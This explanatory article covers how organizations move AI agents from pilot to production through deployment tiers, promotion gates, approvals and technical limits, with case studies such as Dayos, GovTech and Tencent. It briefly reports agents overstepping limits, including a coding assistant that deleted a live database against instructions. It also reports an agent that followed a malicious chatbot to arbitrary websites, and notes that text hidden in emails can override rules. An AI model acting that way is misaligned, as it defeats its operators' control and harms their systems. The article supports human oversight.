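# Deployment Tiers for AI Agents Inside Organizations: From Pilot to Production

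## What a deployment tier is

A deployment tier is a stage in introducing an AI agent into an organization's own work. Each tier limits who may use the agent, what it may access and what it may do without a person's approval. The basic scheme has three tiers. In a pilot, a few people use the agent and someone reviews its work closely. In a limited deployment, the agent does live work within narrow bounds. In production, it does routine work across the organization. Published schemes differ in the number and names of their tiers, but in all of them the limits start narrow and widen as evidence comes in. Software engineers have long released new versions of a program to a small share of users before everyone else, and medical researchers similarly test a new drug on a small group before a large one.

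An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps and can act through tools, for example by changing a record or sending a message, though there is no agreed definition. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, describes agents by their common features, as systems that plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, toward a goal that a user has set. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) distinguishes agents, which work out the steps themselves from a goal and constraints that people have set, from ordinary automation, where someone has fixed every step in advance. Most business systems mix the two. The adopting organization is the company, hospital or public body that uses the agent in its own operations. It may have bought the agent from a vendor and know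 little about the model inside.

A hypothetical company's internal IT desk receives 2,000 tickets a week. The company wants an agent to read each ticket and resolve what it can, using tools that reset passwords, install software and change access permissions (the settings that determine which files and systems an employee can open). These are ordinary IT tasks. *Helping the helpdesk* (Ward, 2026) describes agents that work out the steps for resolving a routine support request and then carry them out. The software company Zendesk launched agents for internal IT and HR requests in October 2026. *Zendesk launches AI agents for employee service tasks* (Salivio, 2026) reports that 300 early customers ran 6 million workflows in five weeks, though this figure measures only volume and is not evidence of quality.

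Promotion moves an agent to a tier with wider limits, and demotion moves it to one with narrower limits. A promotion gate is the decision point between two tiers, with its own criteria, evidence and a named person who signs off. The World Economic Forum gives this role to an "accountable risk owner", who approves the first grant of authority and every later expansion. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) suggests one possible criterion, a minimum score for consistency and safety before the agent leaves a closed test environment. Demotion can be automatic. Under the scheme for coding agents in *Soei* (2026), an agent drops a level when repeated tests or live results push a measure past its threshold, as might happen after a model upgrade.

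### Why organizations do not simply switch an agent on

A company that buys an accounting program tests it, installs it and trains the staff, but the World Economic Forum compares adopting an agent to hiring an employee. The organization assesses what the agent can do, grants it access, arranges supervision and adjusts its job as trust changes. Unlike an employee, an agent has no clear legal status, no moral responsibility and no reputation to lose, so rules and technical limits have to supply whatever restraint those things give a person.

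One reason for caution is that an agent can complete a task once and fail at it the next time. Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on general office-assistant tasks and simulated airline customer service. They ran every task five times, with the model's randomness setting at zero where the model allowed it. Their consistency score for a single task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times in five, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times in five. Averaged over the tasks, consistency was low for all the models. Rewording a request without changing its meaning also changed the results, much more for some models than for others. This matters for an IT desk, where employees describe the same problem in different words.

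Those two sets cover a small part of what agents do, and the newest models in the test date from spring 2026. Later models may be more consistent, but consistency had improved little over 24 months of releases in which accuracy rose substantially. Rabanser and colleagues also found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, so an organization probably can't solve the problem by choosing the strongest model. One successful demonstration doesn't prove much either, so *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends repeated runs, and more of them where results vary or mistakes have more serious consequences.

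An agent also acts on real systems. Sure (2026) points out in *CAGE-1* that a reader can ignore or correct a chatbot's text, whereas an agent's action may already have exposed data or altered a record by the time anyone looks. *EnterpriseVal* (2026) treats wrong content and wrong action as separate failures that need separate measurement. For example, an agent can summarize a ticket perfectly and then install the software on the wrong laptop. Rabanser and colleagues cite a coding assistant from Replit that deleted a live database although its instructions forbade it. IMDA advises enforcing human approval through the surrounding system where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" a rule that exists only in its prompt. A tier that changes an agent's instructions but not its access therefore does little to limit it.

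Testing before deployment can't catch every problem. The World Economic Forum recommends testing agents in a sandbox, a closed copy of an organization's systems where nothing irreversible can happen, but acknowledges that no sandbox fully reproduces live conditions, with their missing information, failing tools and users who change their habits. Sure attributes much of the trouble to combinations. An agent brings together a user's identity, company policy, retrieved documents, its own memory and several tools, which can cause problems together even when each is sound on its own. In one of Sure's examples, an HR agent retrieves an outdated leave policy and also has an old exception stored in its memory. Nobody can write a test for every such combination. IMDA concludes that organizations should roll agents out gradually and keep monitoring them, since they can't foresee all the risks.

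If a person had to approve everything indefinitely, the company would save little at 2,000 tickets a week, and IMDA calls continuous human oversight of all agent workflows impractical at scale. Tiers let an organization avoid both permanent review and handing over authority all at once. Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026) argue in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* that an organization should grant authority in stages, basing each step on demonstrated reliability. This is an argument rather than a finding, because the paper's email agent is an illustration that was not deployed.

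### Four scales that people confuse

When someone reports that an agent is "at level 3", the number can refer to at least four different things.

| Scale | What it describes | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment stage | How widely the organization uses the agent | Pilot | Production |
| Autonomy level | How much the agent may do before a person must approve | A person approves every step | A person reads the log afterwards |
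| Risk class of an action | How much harm a mistake would do, and whether anyone can undo it | Looking up a ticket's status | Granting administrator rights |
| Organizational maturity | How well the organization can control, trace and stop its agents | No record of what an agent did | Named owners, complete logs, a tested way to stop the agent |

A deployment tier is a position on the top row of the table, although its rules will usually limit the agent's autonomy and actions too. The word "tier" also has other uses. On an IT help desk, "Tier 1" traditionally means the first line of support, and the World Economic Forum uses tiers to distinguish agents that stay inside one organization from those that deal with others.

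*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. It treats the level as a design decision that can be separated from how capable the agent is. Researchers often blur this distinction. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks.

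The oil company ExxonMobil deliberately separates what an agent can do from what it is permitted to do. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, describe two of its systems in live use, each with one level less autonomy than its capability would allow. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling-sensor data. It could do this unsupervised, but a badly judged repair can corrupt data that other systems depend on, so a person supervises it and approves consequential actions. The other may only advise the engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year, because they have no independent record against which to check its conclusions, and nobody can undo the choice of a wrongly sized piece of equipment once it is down a well. Zheng and colleagues add that the level of autonomy also depends on how much delegation the organization is prepared to accept. They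 report no error rates for either system, so the cases show that a company can run agents this way, but not whether ExxonMobil chose the right levels.

Risk class is a property of the action. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) explicitly distinguishes whether a person must approve an action, which the designer decides, from whether anyone can reverse the result, which depends on the action itself. An approval step may prevent a bad deletion, but it doesn't make the deletion easier to undo.

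A case in IMDA's framework resembles the IT-support example. Before replacing its own ticketing system with an agent, the Singapore automation company Dayos scored every type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of tickets, including password resets and access requests, scored as low in severity and fully reversible. The agent resolves these without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent diagnoses the fault and an engineer must approve the fix. The agent does not handle the last 10%, which includes security changes and permission modifications. The same agent therefore has three degrees of freedom within one deployment stage, depending on the ticket.

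Two of those classifications look less settled than they appear from the percentages. The case study gives no rule for where an "access request" ends and a "permission modification" begins, so a company copying the scheme would have to draw that line itself. The password reset is reversible only if the right person asked for it. An impostor who gets a reset gains control of the account, and a second reset won't undo whatever they read in the meantime. An action's risk class therefore depends partly on the checks around it, in this case the identity check.

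Maturity is a property of the organization, and a capable agent doesn't raise it. Sure argues that companies often can't trust an agent's actions because the surrounding controls are immature: identity systems are scattered, accountability is unclear, and nobody can reconstruct what happened from the logs. His framework rates each area of control on five levels, starting at "uncontrolled". *The Deployment Wall* (2026) similarly advises proving governance and identity controls while the agent only assists people, and extending its autonomy afterwards. More concretely, the World Economic Forum says that before an agent goes live, the organization should confirm that it can promptly pause the agent, revoke its access and return the work to its earlier state.

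The IT-support agent can be high on some of these scales and low on others. Suppose it is in production and all 2,000 weekly tickets pass through it, but when a ticket requests a change to access permissions, it only drafts the change for a technician to approve or reject. Its deployment stage is high, its autonomy for that task is low and the risk of the action is high. If the company also keeps poor logs, maturity is low, which the label "production" doesn't show. If the agent is instead in a pilot with 20 volunteers and resets their passwords after an identity check, without human approval, its stage is low and its autonomy for that task is high. Approving "the next level" at a promotion gate without naming the scale could raise any of these, including ones the signer never considered.

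### The IT-support agent in each tier

In the pilot, the company might send the agent perhaps 100 tickets a week from one willing department. The agent reads each ticket and proposes an action, and a technician approves every password reset and installation before it runs. The agent can view current permission settings and draft changes to them, but it lacks the access to apply them. This fits the World Economic Forum's advice to begin with conservative autonomy settings and the least access the job requires.

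A limited deployment might cover several departments and 500 tickets a week. The agent resets passwords by itself once the employee has passed an identity check, and technicians audit a sample afterwards. It still needs a technician's consent to install programs from an approved list, and it passes requests for other programs to a person. It still only drafts permission changes. The company has widened the agent's limits only for password resets, because those are the action it can check best.

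In production the agent receives all 2,000 tickets. It resets passwords and installs listed software without asking. It can also make routine permission changes, such as giving a new employee access to the team's shared folder, but only after a technician approves each one. It still has no access to administrator rights and may never get it.

Ticket volume matters as much as permissions. If the agent mishandles one ticket in 100, the pilot produces about one error a week, and the technician has a chance to stop it before it takes effect. In production, the same rate produces 20 errors a week, some of them in work that nobody reviews beforehand. The pilot's low volume makes it safer, but it also makes rare faults harder to find. A fault that appears in one ticket in 2,000 would turn up about once a week in production and about once in 20 weeks in the pilot.

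## The tier schemes organizations use

The IT-support agent's three tiers differ in six limits: who may use the agent, which tools it can call, which systems and data it can reach, what it may do there, how much it may do or spend, and when a person must approve its actions. An organization can change each limit separately. A tier name such as "pilot" is shorthand for one combination of the six settings, so two companies that both report a "limited deployment" may have set quite different limits.

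A limit can exist in software or only as a written rule. In his CAGE-1 framework, Sure scores a control as "defined" when an organization has documented it but not consistently automated it, and as "enforced" when software applies it while the agent runs. He wants high-risk controls to be at least "enforced" before production. A written staff policy has no effect on an agent that never sees it. If the rule is in the agent's instructions, the agent may still misread it, or an attacker may override it with text hidden in an email or web page. IMDA prefers technical limits, except for risks that are hard to capture in fixed rules, such as harmful content, where a second model may be the better safeguard.

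### Limits in software and on paper

The list of users is probably the easiest limit to enforce. The company's login system admits only the 20 people in the pilot group. If the company just emails other staff asking them to wait, the link will probably spread, and reviewers will get more tickets than they planned for, from untrained users.

An agent with broad access can reveal information that some of its approved users aren't allowed to see. IMDA's rule of thumb for preventing this is that nobody should be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. Knovel Engineering, a Singapore consultancy, tested for such leaks at the property company City Developments Limited, using seven accounts and four areas of the business. The testers logged in as, for example, someone with access only to property data, asked a series of questions leading toward a hotel's fourth-quarter revenue,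 and compared the replies with what an authorized account received.

A company can limit what an agent does by withholding a tool or by making the tool refuse certain calls. An agent with no tool for deleting accounts can't delete them, even if it forgets an instruction not to. This works less well for a computer-use agent, which operates a screen, mouse and keyboard and can do almost anything a person could do at that computer. The company then has to restrict the account the agent uses and the websites it can open. Google and several Singapore government agencies tested such agents for public-sector work. IMDA reports that in some runs the agent visited arbitrary web addresses because a malicious chatbot told it to. A list of permitted websites would have blocked those visits.

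For systems and data, the usual methods are a separate account for the agent, read-only access and a closed environment for risky work. The same tests show why a written rule about data is weak. Testers took an agent that fills in social assistance applications and gave it personal details that the forms didn't need. In a significant number of cases, it included them. In its logged reasoning, it sometimes treated the details as relevant and sometimes treated everything it had received as required. Because the agent was trying to be helpful, a sterner instruction might not have solved the problem, but withholding the data would have.

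The Hong Kong company Terminal 3 reports doing this with its payroll agent. Salaries, ID numbers and bank details stay in a closed area of the hardware, where the calculations also happen. The agent sees only reference codes and general reasons for any problem the system flags.

One tool can usually perform several actions, so some limits belong inside the tool. The IT desk's reset tool can reject every request for an administrator's account, and the installer can accept only names from the approved list. IMDA similarly recommends tools that accept only strictly formatted input. A written rule works only if the agent recognizes an administrator's account, and it could miss an old one with an uninformative name.

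Volume and spending limits need a counter that the agent can't change. Suppose a fault makes the IT agent reset a different employee's password every five seconds. It would lock out 720 people in an hour, and a written limit of 100 tickets a week wouldn't stop it until someone read the log. A cap on each action isn't enough, because an agent that may spend $100 at a time can still do so 500 times. Terminal 3 caps the total with a digital credential, which the HR director issues to the agent before each monthly payroll run. The credential covers only that run and specifies which employee records the agent can use, which expenses it may accept and the maximum bank transfer, set at base salaries plus a margin. The hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks any that exceed it.

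Human approval works as a technical limit when the tool holds an action until the right person has consented. Software can verify that someone clicked "approve", but not that they read the request. Sure gives the invented example of a finance agent that receives a request to pay a vendor $75,000, under a policy that requires extra approval above $50,000. The agent can prepare the payment, but the system must not send it without that approval, even though the agent's memory shows that the company has paid this vendor before. If the threshold appears only in a policy document, the agent may treat the earlier payment as permission. IMDA adds that the system should refuse by default when no approver is available or when an agent attempts a new kind of action that no approval rule covers.

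### Three published schemes

The research and advisory firm Gartner (2026) published a scheme of four autonomy levels in May 2026. An "observe" agent only reads specified data and shows results to the person who asked. An "advise" agent also drafts and recommends, but people carry out the work. At the third level, the agent can change records or send messages after a person approves each action. At the fourth, it acts alone within set limits while people review exceptions, logs and overall results.

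Gartner recommends adding controls at each level. Agents that only observe need little more than limited data access, user logins, usage logs and basic testing. Agents that advise also need accuracy tests and user training, since a person who carries out an agent's bad advice does as much damage as an agent acting on its own. For agents that act autonomously, Gartner recommends adding continuous monitoring, rapid rollback, a named owner and "circuit breakers" that stop the agent when a measurement crosses a threshold.

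Gartner's case for levels is that strict rules for every agent slow down harmless ones and encourage staff to build their own without telling anyone, while loose rules leave the most autonomous agents with too few controls. Gartner also predicts that by 2027, 40% of enterprises will demote or shut down autonomous agents because of governance gaps they discovered only after an incident. The announcement gives no method for this forecast, and Gartner sells advice on the problem, so the forecast is best treated as an informed guess.

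CAGE-1 has five readiness levels and starts lower, with an experimental agent that stays in a sandbox. Sure thinks most enterprises should begin with the next two levels, an "assisted" agent that retrieves and summarizes information and a "supervised" one that prepares actions for approval. A "controlled" agent can carry out a limited set of actions itself. At the top level, "assured", the main added requirement is that the organization can show that its controls stopped invalid actions before they took effect, and can reconstruct the decisions afterwards.

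IMDA lists three ways to control a gradual rollout but doesn't number its steps. An organization can limit which users get the agent, for example starting with trained or experienced staff; which tools the agent can use, starting with more secure, pre-approved connections; and which systems it can reach, starting with lower-risk internal ones.

| Scheme | What changes from step to step | Steps, narrowest first | When the agent can first change a live record | What the scheme leaves open |
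|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner | How much the agent may do without a person | 1 Observe, 2 Advise, 3 Act with approval, 4 Act autonomously | Level 3, after a person approves the action | Number of users, volume, spending |
| CAGE-1 (Sure) | Autonomy, and proof that the controls work | 0 Experimental, 1 Assisted, 2 Supervised, 3 Controlled, 4 Assured | Level 2, after a person approves the action | Number of users, volume, spending |
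| IMDA | Users, tools and systems, each on its own | No numbered steps | Depends on the tools and approvals chosen | Order, pace and criteria for each step |

The same level number means different things in the two schemes. A level 2 agent can't change anything under Gartner's scheme, but it can make changes with approval under CAGE-1. At level 3, Gartner requires a person to approve every action, while Sure lets the agent carry out some actions alone. A buyer told that a product is "level 3" should ask which scheme the vendor means, because the answer determines whether a person must approve everything the agent does.

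Neither ladder distinguishes a pilot from production. An agent at Gartner's top level could serve 20 people or 20,000. IMDA's advice fills this gap by addressing users and systems directly, but it doesn't define stages. A company that wants both stages and rollout guidance needs to combine them, for example by using a ladder to describe an agent's autonomy and IMDA's list to plan its rollout.

A ladder may also suggest that every agent should climb it. *From Pilots to Programs* (2026), by a Microsoft product team, draws on more than 1,000 customer engagements and describes three modes: agents assist people, execute work or make something new possible. It calls these "choices, not stages". The post promotes Microsoft's own frameworks, but the point seems right. For example, there were good reasons to keep ExxonMobil's system for field reports advisory, however well it performed. Microsoft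 agrees with Gartner that controls should increase when an agent starts executing work, and says the agent then needs a named owner, clear limits and a plan for when something goes wrong.

### GovTech widens one limit at a time

GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital government services, introduced two coding agents, Windsurf and GitHub Copilot's agent mode, in October 2025 and added Claude Code in April 2026. These agents plan changes to software and carry them out on a developer's computer. According to the case study that IMDA published, GovTech first tested for common failures and attacks, such as invented output and attempts to manipulate the agent, and put technical controls in place.

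The first phase set three limits. Only GovTech's own employees could use the agents, because they were a smaller group that the agency could train. They could use the agents only on systems that were not critical infrastructure and had lower levels of data access. They could not connect the agents to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of linking agents to other software and data. The agents could still plan and carry out work in several steps with their built-in abilities, so the limits restricted where the agents could be used and what they could connect to more than how independently they could work.

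During this phase, GovTech prepared for the next one by setting up central logging and trying out a way for developers to connect to approved MCP servers from a closed environment. Testers attacked these safeguards to see if they held. The second phase, which was beginning when IMDA published the case, opens the agents to developers in other government agencies, then to outside vendors and contractors. The MCP connections roll out on a separate schedule, first to GovTech's developers, starting with the design tool Figma, and then gradually to the rest of the government.

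New users therefore start with a familiar set of tools while experienced users try the new ones. If GovTech had opened the agents to every agency and connected them to outside tools in the same week, it would have struggled to tell whether a rise in problems came from untrained users or from the tools.

The agency also loosened some controls after hearing how they worked in practice. Developers can now choose to run an agent in a sandbox built into their operating system, where it can run some commands without asking each time. The sandbox limits what the agent can reach, which may be worth the loss of some approvals if developers had become used to approving everything. GovTech also dropped the complicated local setup that its first MCP scheme required. Tedious controls give people a reason to avoid them, which can lead to the unofficial development that Gartner warns about.

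GovTech's account is useful mainly for the order of its steps. It gives no incident rate, number of users or threshold that the first phase had to meet, so another organization could copy the steps without knowing when to move from one to the next.

### Dayos divides the work by ticket

Dayos applies different limits to different tickets within one deployment. The agent resolves about 60% of tickets itself, needs an engineer's approval for 30% and does not handle the riskiest 10%. IMDA's case study also describes how the agent works through a ticket.

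For a simple ticket, the agent proposes an action and the user confirms or objects, and they repeat this until they can close the ticket. For a harder one, the agent checks logs, queries the systems involved, identifies a probable cause and writes up a proposed fix for the engineer. Dayos intends to reconsider some of the forbidden work once safeguards such as real-time anomaly detection have worked in live use.

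The user's confirmation can catch a misunderstanding, but it won't catch a request that the user shouldn't have made, because the same person makes the request and confirms it. Only the audit of sample tickets every two weeks is left to catch those requests. In the hypothetical IT desk, 60% of 2,000 tickets is 1,200 a week, so about 2,400 automated tickets would pass between audits. Access that the agent granted wrongly could remain in place for two weeks, or much longer if the ticket wasn't in the sample.

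The agent itself sorts the tickets, judging the urgency and complexity of each one. If that judgment alone decided which rules applied, one misreading could let a security change go through automatically. A limit built into the tool would still apply if the agent misclassified the ticket. In a press release about the case, Dayos (2026) says that its platform has such controls, which block unauthorized tool calls regardless of the agent's reasoning, and that each agent has its own credential.

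Dayos reports that it replaced its old ticketing system in 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in license fees. However, it sells the platform it built the agent on, and it gives no error rate for any of the three groups. The case is therefore evidence that a company can run such a scheme, but not that the agent makes few mistakes.

### Three more companies' own accounts

The schemes in this part are self-reported. The companies supplied the case studies to IMDA, and none of the three includes error or incident rates.

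The pharmaceutical company MSD, which has 75,000 employees, uses five levels of agency to decide how closely to examine a proposed agent. The level depends on what the agent may do, what data it can use and how much human oversight it has, among other factors. Agents at the lower levels get a quick review, those in the middle go through an AI impact assessment, and those at the top go to MSD's technical architects for review and, where appropriate, testing. MSD was also building a gateway to check agents' actions against policy at runtime, and planned to finish it before enabling the higher levels. By default, MSD confines agents that come with purchased software to that software, because the vendor may never have tested them in other systems.

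Tencent sets approvals by type of action in CodeBuddy, a coding agent that its engineers use. The agent can read files freely. It needs approval to edit them, which expires at the end of the session. It also needs approval to run a system command, but that approval can be permanent for the command or project. This seems backwards, since a system command can edit files and do much else. Tencent partly compensates by checking for suspicious commands even among those a developer has approved. For example, if a developer has allowed a command that fetches a documentation page, and a later version also writes an unexpected file, CodeBuddy can require new approval.

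At Bank of Singapore, a subsidiary of OCBC, agents draft a memo on the source of a customer's wealth from tax filings, company reports and other documents. They extract information, draft and check, and they run only when a predefined workflow starts them. People review the work at critical points and make every decision about the customer. The bank describes no plan to let the agents make those decisions, so the system could be in routine production for years and remain at Gartner's "advise" level.

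### What a survey of working agents found

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on a wider group, with interviews of 20 teams and 306 survey responses from people who build agents, all collected between April and November 2025. Its main survey results cover only the 86 systems that were in production or a pilot. Every question was optional, so many figures are based on fewer than 86 answers.

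Of the 60 of those systems with data, 68% carried out at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% carried out fewer than five. Among the 20 teams interviewed, 16 had laid out the sequence of work in advance. For example, one agent that helps clinicians obtain insurance approval always checks coverage, then medical necessity, then risks. It decides how to do each part but can't change the order. Only one team let its agent explore freely, in a sandbox with strict automatic checks on the result.

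Nearly all the limits described above also appeared in the interviews. Some teams released agents to their own employees first, because mistakes there did less harm and experts were close at hand. About half of the surveyed systems mainly served employees. One agent investigated technical failures and wrote reports for engineers but could not change the live systems. Other teams checked an agent's changes in a sandbox before applying them, gave it the same access rights as its user, or put a simplified interface between the agent and the real system. These controls matter because 69% of the systems retrieved confidential data. Pan and colleagues found that teams paid more attention to output quality than to security, for which they relied on restrictions such as read-only access.

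Neither Gartner's levels nor CAGE-1's include a limit on steps. Steps are easy to count, and a limit on them is easy to enforce and stops small errors from compounding for too long. But the number of steps is a crude measure of danger, because a single step can delete a database, while ten steps could all be harmless searches.

The survey can't establish that tight limits get agents into production. Pan and colleagues found that research prototypes ran for many more steps than deployed systems, and they interpret this as teams restricting agents when they deploy them. The same pattern would appear if simple agents were more likely to reach deployment. Respondents also came largely from the researchers' professional networks. Pan and colleagues recommend using the findings as evidence of how practitioners think, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

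The figures are also a year old, and the interviewed teams were using models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3. Whether the limits have loosened since then depends partly on why teams imposed them. In *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) argued that the limits reflected real weaknesses in the models. Even the best model of December 2025 failed about 40% of their 150 customer-support tasks at a simulated online shop. If model weakness is the main reason, teams should be able to loosen the limits as models improve. Pan and colleagues suggest that teams may deliberately keep humans involved, because the results of many tasks can't be verified quickly. For instance, a mistake by an AI agent in insurance may come to light only when a claim is delayed or money is lost. A stronger model makes fewer such mistakes, but the remaining ones are no easier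 to detect. Each explanation is probably true of some tasks, so an organization should know which one applies before it relaxes a limit for a new model.

### One level for the agent, or one for each action?

A single level for the whole agent is easy to understand and administer. One person can sign for it, staff can remember it, and a company with hundreds of agents can use it to decide which ones need a thorough review, as MSD does. A single level also suits an agent that does only one kind of work, such as the one that drafts memos at Bank of Singapore.

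No single level works well for an agent that does both trivial and dangerous things. Suppose the hypothetical IT desk had the same mix of tickets as Dayos and kept the riskiest 10% away from the agent, leaving it 1,800 tickets a week. At Gartner's third level, a person must approve every action. With one approval per ticket and three minutes for each, technicians would spend 90 hours a week on approvals. If they approved only the 600 moderately risky tickets, they would spend 30. Moving the agent up to the fourth level would save those 30 hours as well, but the agent would then carry out 600 riskier fixes without anyone checking them first.

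Setting a level for each action avoids this but requires more rules. An agent with 40 actions in each of three systems could need 120 decisions, and somebody has to revisit them whenever a tool changes. Companies can reduce the work by grouping similar actions and blocking any action they haven't classified.

A more serious objection is that actions that are harmless separately can be harmful in combination. A list that rates each action by itself might allow the IT agent to read a confidential ticket and to send an email, and the agent could then email the confidential details to the wrong person. Someone who assessed the agent as a whole would be more likely to notice that it can do both.

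Organizations seem to favor setting levels for each action within an overall stage. Dayos and Tencent vary approval by the type of work, and several of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed required approval only at critical steps. GovTech controlled the overall rollout through users, tools and systems. None of these organizations reports comparing the two designs, so their choices don't show which one prevents more harm.

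The IT desk would then use the deployment stage to set who can use the agent, how many tickets it receives and which systems it can reach. It would set approval requirements separately for resets, installations and permission changes. The company would also need some rules for combinations of actions. For example, after the agent opens a confidential ticket, the software could block it from messaging anyone outside the IT department until that ticket is closed.

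## What an agent must show to be promoted, and who decides

After some weeks in the pilot, the IT desk's team wants the agent to reset passwords without a technician's approval. At the promotion gate, somebody has to decide whether the evidence supports that. Under the test in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a change needs a gate if it lets the agent carry out even one consequential request that its old limits would have stopped. Dropping the approval for resets meets that test, and so would connecting the agent to the payroll system.

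The World Economic Forum's playbook of May 2026 contains a template for such decisions, the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile (ACAP). An organization keeps one profile for each workflow, so the same agent would have separate profiles for IT support and for HR. Each profile has seven sections, covering the agent's purpose, setting, authority, controls, evidence for promotion, monitoring and sign-offs. Section E, "Evaluation evidence and promotion gates", records what the agent has to show. The Forum developed the playbook with the consulting firm Capgemini from workshops and interviews. It gives no data on how agents authorized this way have performed, so it is best read as a description of a careful process.

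### The steps of a gate

In the Forum's process, the team chooses its tests and passing scores during the design phase, before it has any results, because a team that sees the results first can easily set a passing score just below them. The deployment owner, who answers for the agent's work, and the accountable risk owner then approve these criteria.

Even a passing score chosen in advance can be too low. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a gate for a marketing-analytics assistant that had completed 92–95% of its tasks in early runs. Maiorano set the passing score at 80%, so the assistant could get at least 12 percentage points worse and still pass. This is a reasonable way to detect a broken release, but it doesn't establish that 80% is good enough for the job. An organization needs to know that before it gives an agent more authority.

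The Forum says an agent must meet the thresholds for its risk tier, perform repeatably across runs and cover the high-impact edge cases, but it gives no numerical thresholds, so each organization decides what scores are good enough. This is defensible, since a wrong password reset does more harm than a wrongly booked meeting room. But two companies can both follow the template with very different standards. At 1,000 resets a week, a company that requires 90% accuracy accepts up to 100 wrong resets, while one that requires 99.9% accepts at most one.

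The Forum suggests current human performance as a starting point for a threshold, but many teams don't have that figure. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 39% of respondents compared their agent with existing software or human work, and 26% said that no meaningful baseline existed. One team in the interviews had replaced an HR process that combined people and older software, which made a direct comparison difficult. The IT desk could get a baseline by recording its technicians' error rate and response times before the pilot starts.

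Next, the team gathers evidence about one version of the agent. A version is a specific combination of model, instructions, tools and access settings, since changing any of them can change what the agent does. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) tested the same models in a weak setup and in a fuller one with better instructions, reference material, tool descriptions and safeguards. For a mid-sized model, the share of adversarial test turns with a defect fell from 49.8% in the weak setup to 0.5% in the fuller one. The tests deliberately provoked failures, so neither figure predicts everyday performance, but the difference shows that a model's test results are a poor guide to how an agent built on it will behave.

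The evidence also has to match the authority the agent would receive. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* distinguishes evidence that an agent can analyze a problem from evidence that it can act alone. Suppose technicians have accepted 500 permission changes that the IT agent drafted. This shows that the agent drafts well, but not what it would do if the permissions system timed out halfway through a change and it had to decide whether to retry.

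*Soei* applies this idea to coding agents by requiring different evidence at each level. An agent that only suggests code needs no evidence. To edit files without approval at each step, an agent must have verified every claim about its work or flagged it as unverified. An agent that merges and deploys code unattended also needs a signed record of where each piece of work came from and a log that others can replay.

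In the Forum's template, the adopting team prepares the evidence with the developers and subject experts, and the deployment owner and risk owner then approve the release. The deployment owner usually has a reason to want the promotion, since faster resets make the IT desk look good. The risk owner's approval is therefore more informative, but only if the risk owner is someone else who doesn't depend on the project's success. The Forum also tells organizations to decide in advance what happens when the risk owner and the person running the agent disagree, but it doesn't say whose view should prevail.

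Their decision needs more options than yes and no. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte et al., 2026) describes a gate that an Italian IT consulting firm uses to assess clients' systems that answer questions from company documents. The gate has four outcomes: promote, manual review, block and "not evaluable". Missing evidence can lead to a review or to "not evaluable", but never to promotion. If the IT desk lost a week of identity-check logs, it would have to treat that week's resets as unmeasured, even if nobody had complained about them.

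Another AI model may provide some of the evidence by grading the agent's work, but this judge can fail without any visible sign. Zeloni and colleagues tested how well two models could identify answers that the source documents didn't support, using 1,200 test cases each. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the cheap model scored 0.60, even though its grades were always correctly formatted and came with plausible explanations. The stronger model, GPT-4o, scored 0.78 overall but ranged from 0.62 on legal contracts to 0.88 on the easiest of the 12 datasets. Current models may judge better, but an organization can't know how well a judge works on its own tickets without comparing it with human graders. The AGO procedure requires this comparison before the judge's scores can influence a decision.

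Zeloni and colleagues also simulated how often a gate would approve a new version that was actually five percentage points worse than the old one. A simple comparison of pass rates, with a three-point allowance, approved 29–42% of the worse versions, depending on the number of test cases. Their stricter statistical settings reduced this to 22–35%, but also blocked or sent to review 24–49% of versions that were no worse. Their more lenient settings gave roughly the same protection as the simple comparison. A statistically sound gate can therefore still approve many worse versions, mainly when the test set is small.

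The last step is to write a record, which should identify the agent's version, the evidence, the limits the signers approved, their names and the date of the next review. For the IT desk, one entry might read: "Version 14, password resets only, no administrator accounts, up to 500 tickets a week, review in six months." This prevents later claims that someone approved "the agent" in general, and if a reset goes wrong, an investigator can see what the signers knew.

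### A promotion rule based on corrections

*The Digital Apprentice* (2026), by Weber and Taneja of the company Pheo, contains one of the few published promotion rules precise enough to test. The rule applies to each skill separately. An agent starts by only observing. With a person's authorization, it moves to a sandbox, where a supervisor reviews every draft. It can then advance to producing work that a person approves before it takes effect, and finally to acting alone under monitoring.

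The last two promotions use the same rule. The organization divides the agent's outputs into successive windows of equal size that don't overlap. The correction rate of a window, written ρ(W), is the number of outputs that a person corrected divided by the number of outputs in the window. To advance at window t, the agent must meet these conditions:

1. Its correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier: ρ(Wₜ) < ρ(Wₜ₋₃).
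2. Its correction rate is no higher than a fixed ceiling: ρ(Wₜ) ≤ τ.
3. If the organization has a validated way to score quality, at least a set proportion of the outputs in the window reach an acceptable score.
4. A person has explicitly authorized the promotion.

Weber and Taneja set the gap at three windows to allow for normal variation, but they do not specify the window size, the ceiling or the quality thresholds. The table applies the two correction conditions to four invented agents, with a ceiling of 5%.

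| Agent | Correction rate in four successive windows | Lower than three windows earlier? | Under the ceiling? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
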